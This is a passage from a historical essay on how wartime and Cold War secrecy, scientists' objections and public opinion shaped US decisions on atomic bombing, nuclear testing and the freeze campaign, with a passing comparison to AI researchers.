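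This was oversight of a kind. Engel had little information, but he used it to check whether the army had overpaid for its houses, and he got some of what he asked for. He could not ask what the weapon would do or whom it would kill, which a voter might have cared about more, because he did not know the project was building a bomb.

### Did fear of an inquiry help to drop the bomb?

Engel's threat also matters because officials knew that the secrecy would end with the war and that someone would then ask what the money had bought. This is latent opinion at work inside a secret program. On 3 March 1945 James F. Byrnes, who ran Roosevelt's Office of War Mobilization, warned the president that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that Congress would not investigate the project at all if it succeeded and would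 investigate nothing else if it failed, a remark Makhijani quotes from Groves's memoirs.

These two remarks are about finishing the bomb. They show that officials had a motive to succeed, but a successful test in the desert would also have shown that the money had produced something. In March, Byrnes himself suggested that outside scientists review the project, so he does not seem to have been determined to continue regardless.

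The best evidence on the decision to use the bomb is a note Groves wrote about a talk with Patterson on 27 March 1945, which *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers 2002) quotes at length. Patterson had asked whether anyone was "flinching" from using the weapon. Groves had heard no such rumors, and he thought backing out would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. After Truman became president in April, Byrnes represented him on the committee that advised on the bomb's use. Byrnes wanted to use it quickly to show results, according to his biographer David Robertson, whom Makhijani cites.

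There are good reasons to doubt that this fear decided anything, starting with the dates. At a meeting on 5 May 1943, the military committee in charge of the project already considered the Japanese fleet the best first target. That was a month before Stimson had to turn Truman away, and long before anyone could have worried about explaining an unused bomb.

Truman's reaction to the project's cost is another difficulty. He had tried to investigate the project himself, so he should have been the first to ask about its cost. But when Groves and Stimson briefed him on 25 April 1945, he "did not show any concern" about the spending, as Groves noted with some relief. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* publishes the documents from that meeting, which lasted no more than 45 minutes.

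Several historians also explain the bombing without any reference to Congress. An essay in Not Even Past finds very little evidence that Truman ever actively decided to drop the bombs. He did not interfere with a process that already had enormous momentum when he took office. Others stress the wish to end the war and save American lives, or to intimidate the Soviet Union, which Byers finds more convincing. The Allies had also burned whole cities with ordinary bombs by then, so killing civilians from the air was no longer new.

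Fear of an inquiry probably made officials more anxious to finish the bomb, and it would have made the bomb awkward to shelve. But nobody with power over the decision was seriously proposing to shelve it, so the fear could have changed little. What effect it had was to push the program forward, because an official who expects voters to ask about wasted money has a reason to complete a secret weapon, even if the same voters might have been appalled by it.

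Some officials considered how people would react to the killing. According to *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 newspaper report on the project's declassified papers, Marshall wanted to warn the Japanese before bombing them, to offset the "opprobrium" that might follow. He did not get his way. Stimson, however, had Kyoto, the old Japanese capital, taken off the target list, although Groves wanted to bomb it first. One reason, according to Stimson's diary, was the expected reaction of the Japanese public. He told Truman on 24 July that destroying the city might leave the Japanese too bitter to side with America against the Soviet Union after the war. He may also have had other motives.

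When addressing Americans, officials dealt with the moral problem mainly through wording. On 9 August Truman told them the first bomb had fallen on "Hiroshima, a military base". The same day, a government memo advised stressing the military character of the targets in all public statements, because the new weapon made the country morally vulnerable.

### The scientists who objected

The people who built the bomb were best placed to object in time, but secrecy limited them too. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, believed until the German surrender that Germany was the target, and he was amazed when Makhijani told him about the meeting of May 1943. By late 1944 an American intelligence mission had found that the German program had made almost no progress, and one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left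 the project that December. The army barred him from discussing his reasons with colleagues. It is impossible to know how many others would have left with him if they had known in 1943 what the planners knew.

Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago finished their urgent work earlier, so they had time to think about the bomb's consequences. The army told the younger ones to meet only in twos and threes. Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of an atomic bomb, tried to get a meeting with Roosevelt through a letter from Albert Einstein, but the president died before opening it. Szilard then went to see Byrnes, who by Szilard's account thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable.

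The Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, came next. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it for a committee led by the physicist James Franck. The report warned, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes, that other countries might have bombs within ten years. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would lose America public support around the world and start an arms race, so the committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place.

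The Franck Report came too late, because the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up without telling Congress, had already recommended on 1 June 1945 that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering memo that played it down. A panel of four scientists (Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton) then replied that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. The public could not read the Franck Report until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it on 1 May 1946.

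The objectors got a hearing, which is more than most citizens would have had, but from a body that had already decided. The panel also shows that people with the same training and facts could disagree, so Oppenheimer's group need not have been ignorant or intimidated to reach its answer.

Szilard tried once more with *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first successful test. He and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed it. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender.

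Colonel Kenneth Nichols urged Groves to send the scientists' papers to the president. Groves held them until 1 August, then sent them to Stimson's office, and they never reached Truman. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and in many cases recorded when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who has published the petition and the signers' names, thinks it reasonable to conclude that the army used these lists to retaliate.

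Compton had meanwhile asked for a poll of the Chicago staff. The chemist Farrington Daniels reported 150 votes in Daniels's *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the groups he polled. (He dated the vote to Thursday, July 18, but that day was a Wednesday.)

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
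| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer a new chance to surrender | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then offer a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People can cite the result for almost any position. Five in six voters rejected bombing a city at once, as the government was about to do, but only 19 of the 150 ruled out using the bomb in the war. The winning option is ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over a bay or the destruction of a small town. Compton sent the poll up the chain of command with the petition, and both ended up in the same place.

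None of these people had threatened to stop working. By the time of the July petition, twenty days before the bombing of Hiroshima, a threat would have had little effect because they had already given the army what it needed. That may not be true of AI researchers in the middle of a project.

### What the public did once it knew

Gallup polled Americans between 10 and 15 August 1945, the week Japan surrendered, and found that 85% approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved. A survey for *Fortune* magazine later that year offered more choices. A little over half of respondents thought the United States was right to drop the two bombs, and almost a quarter wished it had quickly dropped many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. About one in seven would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb on an unpopulated place first.

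These people learned of the bomb and of the victory within about a week, and almost everything they knew came from the government. Their answers are therefore poor evidence of what they would have said if they had been told about the project in 1944. Still, nothing suggests that secrecy protected the bomb from a hostile public. Wartime voters would probably have let the government build it, and might have been less troubled by its use than the Chicago scientists were. The project is a clear case of a public learning about a program too late to influence it, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a public disapproves.

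Outsiders did have some effect on the argument that followed, which was over who should control atomic energy. In October 1945 Truman called for quick passage of the May–Johnson bill, which drew on a draft by the Interim Committee. It would have given sweeping powers to a commission on which military officers could serve. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) notes that the bill also set penalties of up to ten years in prison for breaking its secrecy rules. Groves, Bush and James Conant, another senior adviser on the bomb, testified for it. Oppenheimer and Fermi found it acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge did not, according to Atomic Archive.

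They had a great advantage over the petitioners of July because they could now speak in public. Scientists testified before congressional committees and gave statements to the press. *Time* reported that the chemist Harold Urey favored a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. The scientists were also famous. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article from the period that called them "awesome creatures" for having built the bomb. Protesters without that standing might not have received the same hearing.

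The scientists also had allies inside the government. James Newman, a lawyer in the office that handled the return to a peacetime economy, disliked the May–Johnson bill and helped Senator Brien McMahon write a rival one, which McMahon introduced in December. Truman came to support civilian control. The scientists' campaign stalled the May–Johnson bill and gave civilian officials time and arguments. The campaign might well have failed if the president had stayed firmly on the army's side.

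Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, so the reaction lag was just under a year. The scientists had won on oversight, because the act put the program under five civilian commissioners. But this binding constraint was narrow. It limited what the army could do without ending or slowing the making of bombs. Urey's proposed worldwide ban got nowhere, and the new Atomic Energy Commission went on to build a large arsenal.

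The campaigners arguably lost ground on secrecy. In February 1946, while the Senate was working on the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators tightened its rules on information. The Act created "restricted data", a category that Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) calls new and sweeping. It covered all information about making atomic weapons unless the commission decided to release it. The worst offenders could face the death penalty, which the May–Johnson bill had not proposed. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that grew out of the campaign, points out that under this approach the government can classify weapons information that private people have produced without government involvement. Wartime secrecy had depended on army orders and the goodwill of editors, but after the public debate it was required by statute.

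### A secret debate about a bigger bomb

Three years later the government had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced the test in September. According to *Atomic Shield*, the official history by Hewlett and Duncan, the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met from 28 to 30 October. They advised against a crash program to build the new weapon and wanted the government to declassify enough about it to state its policy publicly. Three of the five commissioners agreed that the country should not go ahead.

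All of this stayed secret for about two days. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado said on television that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one used on Nagasaki. Johnson, a sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, was complaining at the time that scientists could not keep secrets. Hardly anyone noticed his remarks until the *Washington Post* reported them on 18 November.

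The hydrogen bomb was by now only loosely secret, and the public had about ten weeks to respond before Truman decided, but no large movement against it appeared. Most of the pressure in Congress came from supporters of the bomb, including McMahon, whose legislation had put the program under civilian commissioners. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work would continue. A Gallup poll early that year found that a large majority favored building the weapon.

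The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, had argued for a broader review of nuclear policy first. According to his journal, Truman told him at their last meeting that they could have gone through all this quietly if Senator Johnson had kept his mouth shut. Truman said there had been so much talk in Congress, and people were so excited, that he had no real alternative to going ahead. This is unusually direct evidence that opinion, both mobilized and expected, pushed a president toward the weapon.

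Truman may have overstated the public's effect on his decision. He was rejecting an official's advice, and blaming the public was a polite way to do it. At the same meeting, he had also asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb and was told that it could. The military chiefs wanted the bomb too. Truman would quite possibly have made the same decision without any public discussion, perhaps a few months later.

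Opponents spoke out only afterwards. On 4 February twelve physicists, including Bethe, asked the government to promise never to use the new bomb first. Bethe then wrote an article about the bomb for *Scientific American*. In March an Atomic Energy Commission official supervised the burning of thousands of copies of the magazine, on the grounds that the article revealed secrets. *Born secret* (2021), another review of Wellerstein's book, adds that the statements the commission objected to had all been made public before.

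## Did fear of fallout end nuclear testing in the atmosphere?

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The testers expected an explosion equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million, about a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust, known as fallout, landed on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. The crew fell ill, and radiation contributed to one member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects declassified documents on the argument that followed, which led nine years later to a treaty against testing in the atmosphere.

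Voters could not object to the Manhattan Project because they had never heard of it, but they knew about the nuclear tests and had years to object to them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the tests, kept the bomb designs secret but did not hide that it was setting off bombs, so the testing program was a shallow secret.

### Evidence that anyone could collect

Fallout also gave objectors evidence of their own. The AEC controlled the test sites and most of the measurements made near them, but wind carried fallout far beyond the sites. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes radioactive rain over Chicago in 1955 and strontium-90 in wheat and milk in 1959. Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that a university chemist could measure without a security clearance. The body stores it in bones and teeth as it does calcium, so children who drink contaminated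 milk absorb it as they grow.

The AEC denied that the tests harmed anyone's health and attacked its critics, while its internal studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Burr and Montford note that a 2001 federal study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

At the end of 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth so that it could measure the fallout in them. It collected roughly 300,000 teeth over the following decade or so. The first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. This was much easier for parents to understand than an argument about missile accuracy. But the results came too late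 to influence the first halt in testing, which had begun three years earlier.

### How alarm became a campaign

During the 1956 presidential campaign, the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. The historian Lawrence Wittner's *Looking Back* credits the magazine editor Norman Cousins with helping to persuade him. Richard Nixon, then vice president, called restrictions on testing a fearful risk. Stevenson lost badly, so testing did not cost Eisenhower the election.

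The organized campaign grew mostly after that. In November 1957 Cousins and others launched the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. The advertisement described a halt to testing as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In May 1960 thousands of people attended a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden, and 5,000 then marched to the United Nations.

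The polls are harder to interpret because they asked about different things. In 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should stop testing if all other countries, including Russia, agreed to stop, and 63% said yes. When Gallup asked in the spring of 1958 about an American halt without that condition, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. By late 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing, and 77% wanted the halt to continue, according to Boyer. But in July 1961 the public approved of testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. The Soviet Union had not yet resumed testing, although Kennedy's advisers suspected it of testing secretly underground.

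Part of this swing reflects the wording, since people who want both sides to stop may still object to stopping alone, but part was probably a real change in opinion. Boyer finds that opposition to testing shrank when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and recovered when they improved. This supports the idea that fear of a rival outweighs opposition, although despite that fear there was still plenty of support for a halt that also bound the rival.

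### Why Eisenhower stopped testing in 1958

Eisenhower's government initially had no interest in limiting nuclear weapons. In History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Wittner cites a 1954 meeting at which senior security officials agreed not to be drawn into negotiations on controlling or abolishing nuclear weapons. The president was less firm, and in May 1954, two months after Bravo, he told the National Security Council that a moratorium would put the Russians on the spot when everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But Lewis Strauss, who chaired the AEC, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule them.

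In September 1956 Eisenhower ordered a study of a test ban, citing public worry about radiation as a reason. SANE did not yet exist, so he was responding to general alarm before the movement had reached him. The following year, when government weapons scientists argued for more tests, he replied that the country faced extremely difficult world opinion and could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

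At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests. A month later the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked a private meeting of advisers whether better weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States". He feared losing Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They finished their report on 21 August, and Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the next day. By early November all three nuclear powers had stopped.

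These private records are good evidence that public opinion mattered, because Eisenhower and Dulles were talking to colleagues, disliked the pressure, and brought it up repeatedly. But the opinion that worried them was largely foreign, and the announcement's timing fits the Soviet halt and the Geneva report better than any protest in America.

Eisenhower also had his own reasons to stop testing. In March 1958 a panel under Hans Bethe, the former head of theory at Los Alamos, expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of that year, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. When Strauss complained about the decision that August, Eisenhower told him that the AEC's position offered only an endless arms race. Public pressure seems to have strengthened the side Eisenhower already leaned towards in an argument within the government.

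The halt came four years and eight months after Bravo. It was voluntary, and any of the three governments could drop it, so it does not count as a binding constraint.

### How a secret mistake weakened the case for a full ban

The three governments then tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. The main difficulty was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science advisers announced new data suggesting this would be much harder than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data came from an Air Force office that had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates challenged the numbers, and even some Air Force scientists wondered about them. But the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a new evaluation found the error.

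This mistake made it harder to agree on a full ban because it implied that a ban would require many more inspections. No outsider could correct it, because scientists in St. Louis could check the AEC's claims about milk and bones but not the Air Force's claims about Soviet earthquakes.

John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss at the AEC, saw an opportunity in the new data. That January he proposed banning tests in the atmosphere and allowing them underground until the two sides had settled how to verify a ban. Dulles thought this was politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for wrecking the talks. In April, while Dulles was in hospital, Eisenhower offered the Soviet government a similar plan, but it rejected the offer and insisted on a full ban. An official who wanted to protect weapons testing had thus proposed the main idea of the 1963 treaty four years earlier.

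The halt ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was under pressure from his own military, which American petitions could do little to relieve. Kennedy approved underground tests within weeks but held off on atmospheric ones until 25 April 1962. Wittner attributes the delay to renewed protest at home. But Kennedy was also still seeking an agreement with Moscow and had supported a test ban since 1956, so the delay is weak evidence that protesters changed his mind. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union set off more than 200 nuclear explosions in 1961 and 1962.

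### An editor carries messages to Moscow

Late in 1962 Pope John XXIII asked Cousins to visit Khrushchev about relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Before he left, Cousins went to see Kennedy, who asked him to convince Khrushchev that the United States really wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about testing.

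The two governments soon got stuck on the number of inspections. Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three a year, because he believed the Americans would settle for about that many. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed. In March 1963 Kennedy met with Cousins for 80 minutes and asked him to see Khrushchev again. Wittner recounts that Cousins and Khrushchev talked for six hours in April, and that by the end Khrushchev had accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding but said the next move was Kennedy's.

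Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech about peace with the Soviet Union and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Kennedy gave the speech at American University in Washington on 10 June and announced new talks. On 2 July Khrushchev dropped his demand for a ban on all tests. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, after 12 days in Moscow, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

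It is hard to say how far Cousins represented the public. He led a large movement, and Wittner argues that this gave him more weight than an ordinary magazine editor. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were also exchanging secret letters, and Kennedy chose Cousins because he was useful. Very few protesters could have run an errand for the pope and spent six hours with Khrushchev. Cousins's clearest contribution was probably the speech. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in Kennedy's White House, thought the State Department would never have proposed it.

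### What the Senate's approval cost

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could probably have blocked this one by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that only energetic testing in every environment could keep America ahead. By August they would accept the treaty in return for four promises, which the journalist I. F. Stone reprinted in The New York Review of Books in May 1970. The government would run an aggressive program of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories well funded and staffed, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and get better at detecting Soviet tests.

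Kennedy also set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins largely planned. Cousins met congressional leaders and held a televised debate with the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of the treaty. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed.

By the time of the vote, the Joint Chiefs had already given their support and the treaty was popular after years of protest, so the margin does not show that the campaign was unnecessary. The vote fits Knopf's view that activists can matter at ratification, when a president wants their help. Before the Senate voted, the treaty's opponents had already won most of what they cared about, which shows how much power they had too.

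### Would the treaty have come without the protests?

Two of Kennedy's senior advisers thought that protest had been decisive. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the AEC, said the treaty resulted from persistent pressure by influential leaders and movements throughout the world. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave SANE, Pauling and Women Strike for Peace most of the credit for moving the president. Both men knew the negotiations well, and Seaborg had little reason to flatter the protesters, who were attacking his agency. Knopf makes a narrower claim, that the protests pushed a test ban to the top of the list of arms control proposals.

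Stone doubted that public opinion alone would have produced the treaty, and he gave more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy of 27 October is good evidence that the crisis mattered. In it he wrote that a settlement over Cuba could make it easier to agree on banning tests (quoted in *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation for the Limited Test*, 2017). The crisis helps explain why the two leaders tried harder in 1963, but test ban talks had started four years before it, so it can't explain why the talks began.

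Khrushchev's own needs help explain why he gave way that July. The arms race was expensive for the poorer Soviet Union, and he wanted to raise living standards. He was also quarreling with China, whose delegation was in Moscow for separate talks when the test ban negotiators arrived. An agreement with the West would isolate the Chinese. The limited ban also suited him because it required no inspectors on Soviet territory. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

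Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries, and especially China, might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. This gave him a strong reason to want some kind of test ban, but only a weak reason to want a limited one, because some of his advisers pointed out that a new nuclear power could develop its weapons underground, and Khrushchev had no wish to act jointly against China. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France, which also refused to sign, conducted 50 in the South Pacific. Fallout therefore continued after 1963, although its largest sources ended that year.

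None of these motives explains very well why the three governments banned atmospheric tests in particular. The difficulty of inspections explains why they left out underground tests, and the laboratories could accept the treaty because they could keep working underground. But the governments could still have failed to agree on anything, as they had for four years. A ban on atmospheric tests was worth having by itself mainly because people were afraid of fallout. In his television address on the treaty, Kennedy praised it for ending the tests that had "so alarmed mankind".

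Underground testing offers a rough comparison. It involved the same weapons and the same rivalry but put far less radiation into milk, and no binding constraint stopped American underground tests until 1992, although a treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in 1974 limited their size. Underground tests were also harder to detect. Still, fear of fallout was probably necessary for the atmospheric ban, while the missile crisis and Khrushchev's troubles largely determined when it came. The reaction lag, from Bravo to the signing of the atmospheric ban, was nine years and five months.

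### Testing goes underground

The United States held 1,030 nuclear tests in all, according to the Hoover Institution. The government kept many of them secret at the time but later declassified the list, which breaks down as follows.

| Years | American tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 194 | 14 |
| 1959–1960 (moratorium) | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 153 | 51 |
| 1964–1968 | 229 | 46 |
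| 1969–1992 | 454 | 19 |

About two-thirds of all American tests therefore took place after the treaty year, all of them underground. Underground tests plainly replaced atmospheric ones, but some comparisons overstate the shift. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but the earlier period included almost three years of moratorium. When Stone telephoned the AEC in April 1970, its press officer counted 98 tests before the treaty and 210 since. Those counts included only tests the AEC had announced, and the actual number before the treaty was more than three times 98.

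Moving the tests underground also made them easier to hide. Over three months in early 1964, seismologists in Edinburgh recorded 13 events at the Nevada test site, while the AEC announced five tests. Outsiders with the right instruments could still detect an explosion, but a seismograph reading was unlikely to frighten parents the way strontium-90 in children's teeth had.

The wider arms race continued too. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told senators in August 1963 that the United States had more than 500 long-range missiles and would have over 1,700 by 1966. Underground tests later helped the weapons laboratories develop missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

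But public concern faded quickly. In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, and by 1965 only 16% did. The Student Peace Union, whose national conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 turned up in the spring of 1964. Boyer gives several reasons for the decline. The treaty and better relations with Moscow made war seem less likely, and enthusiasm for nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image. Nuclear strategy became a specialty that few outsiders could follow, and the weapons became abstract once fallout left the news.

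Stone put this last point more harshly. He thought the campaign had worked because it used people's worries about their own health for an idealistic purpose, and that it lost its force once babies' milk was safe. His explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the others, since the missile crisis ended, relations improved, and the tests moved underground at about the same time.

The test ban satisfied some of the government's critics but not others. Mothers who wanted strontium-90 out of their children's milk got most of what they asked for. SANE had wanted a test ban as a first step towards disarmament, but the arms race sped up and SANE had far fewer supporters left to oppose it.

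### From the 1992 moratorium to the present

Congress halted underground testing in 1992, 29 years after the treaty. It attached a binding nine-month moratorium to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October. The law then allowed a limited number of tests until the autumn of 1996 and none after that unless another country tested. The Soviet Union, the rival that had been the justification for testing, had already stopped its own tests in October 1991 and dissolved that December.

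In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. The country has not held an explosive nuclear test since 1992, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) describes the moratorium as voluntary. According to the report, the president can still authorize a test under certain conditions, and the government aims to be able to carry one out within 24 to 36 months of the decision.

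People harmed by the tests waited almost as long for compensation. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which pays people with certain illnesses linked to Cold War nuclear testing without requiring them to sue. The program lapsed in 2024, and Congress renewed and expanded it in July 2025. By 17 November 2026 the government had received more than 67,000 claims under the renewed law and approved over 14,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Radiation Compensation Program Awards Top $1 Billion* (2026). Coverage will lapse again unless Congress acts by the end of 2027, according to CBS News' *Colorado Congresswoman introduces legislation to update Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. The first law came 27 years after atmospheric testing ended, so compensation can hardly have reduced opposition to the tests.

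In October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Defense Daily's *restarting explosive nuclear testing is a bad idea* reports that an official soon described the planned tests as "noncritical explosions", which are not nuclear explosions. But in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would return to testing. That month a State Department official also accused China of conducting very low-yield tests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

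Yeaw says that testing on an equal basis does not mean going back to huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*. A defense bill that passed the House in December 2025 also kept the ban on atmospheric tests, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Fallout remains an argument against underground tests too. Hours after Trump announced his order, a senator from Nevada warned at an admiral's Senate confirmation hearing that explosive tests would contaminate air, soil and groundwater across the country, according to the Exchange Monitor.

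On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, set off a large underground explosion in Nevada. The agency used only chemical explosives and aimed to get better at detecting other countries' secret nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). That October, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi!* noted that the government had still not said clearly whether it would resume its own nuclear explosions.

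## Did the nuclear freeze movement change American nuclear policy?

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defense researcher, published a four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft built mainly to carry them. The arms race had continued after the 1963 test ban, and by 1980 each country could destroy the other many times over. In 1982, Forsberg's proposal was the main demand at the largest political rally in American history up to then.

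American peace groups had already been campaigning for their own country to stop the nuclear arms race. At a meeting in December 1979, Forsberg urged them to call on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop instead, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She thought the great majority of Americans would agree with that, and Gallup's polls on nuclear tests in the 1950s had suggested the same. The proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people", she said in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

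### A question that non-experts could answer

The weapons Forsberg wanted to stop were shallow secrets. Their designs and targets were classified, but newspapers covered the main programs and Congress voted on their budgets. The most controversial program was the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads. Some of the war planning also became public. President Carter's directive on limited nuclear war leaked almost immediately, and under President Reagan the press obtained another directive, which it described as a plan for winning a long nuclear war.

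People who knew that a weapon existed still had to decide whether the country needed it, and arms control had become a subject for specialists. The freeze let them skip most of the technical argument and decide only whether both sides already had enough weapons. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, argues that this opened a highly technical field to ordinary citizens. Many new books offered more detail. Nautilus Institute's *Freeze the Literature of the Nuclear Weapons Debate* reviews several and finds that together they gave readers enough information to take part in the debate intelligently.

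A freeze at existing levels was fair only if neither side was ahead, and in March 1982 Reagan said that the Soviet Union had a "margin of superiority". According to Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011), the Soviet Union led in land-based missiles, but the United States led at sea and in the air. Voters could not check such claims against the classified estimates, and Reagan used this to argue against a freeze. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* recounts that in April he rejected a freeze on the grounds that only he had "all the facts necessary" to reduce the danger of war.

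The other difficulty was checking that the Soviet Union complied. Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that a complete halt would be easier to verify, using satellites and inspectors on the ground. If a treaty allows some new missiles, somebody has to count them, but under a full freeze any new missile would be a violation. The Texas Observer (1982) reported that satellites, radar and seismic sensors could verify much of a freeze, though experts disagreed about several points, including warhead production. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* was harsher, calling the freeze a false answer to real problems.

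### From town meetings to the Senate

Activists first tested support for the freeze in November 1980, when they put it on the ballot in western Massachusetts. It won easily in districts that also voted for Reagan. His policies and his administration's statements about nuclear war then greatly helped the campaign grow. He planned to raise defense spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986, while cutting 83 social programs. Some of his officials talked about winning a nuclear war, and in October 1981 he said he could imagine a limited nuclear exchange in Europe.

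The table shows the campaign's progress by the end of 1983, with figures from Wittner, Cortright, Maar and Santese (2023), in *The SDI*. The number of votes cast in the state referendums is the campaign's own count.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Votes in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 towns in favor |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favor |
| 12 June 1982 | Rally in New York City | Estimates from 750,000 to one million people |
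| 5 August 1982 | First vote in the House of Representatives | Defeat, 204–202 |
| September and November 1982 | Referendums in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties | Victory in nine states, the District and 34 localities; 11.6 million votes to 7.9 million |
| 1983 | Average of five national polls | 72% for, 20% against |
| May 1983 | Second House vote | Passage of a non-binding resolution |
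| November 1983 | Senate vote | Defeat |

Arizona was the only state to vote no. In California, Reagan's home state, the freeze won by 52% to 48%. Both his daughters supported it.

Some of this support was weak. In a March 1982 *Newsweek* poll, 60% of respondents favored a freeze, but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one. Many people were agreeing with an idea that sounded sensible, and it was unclear how many would change their vote over it.

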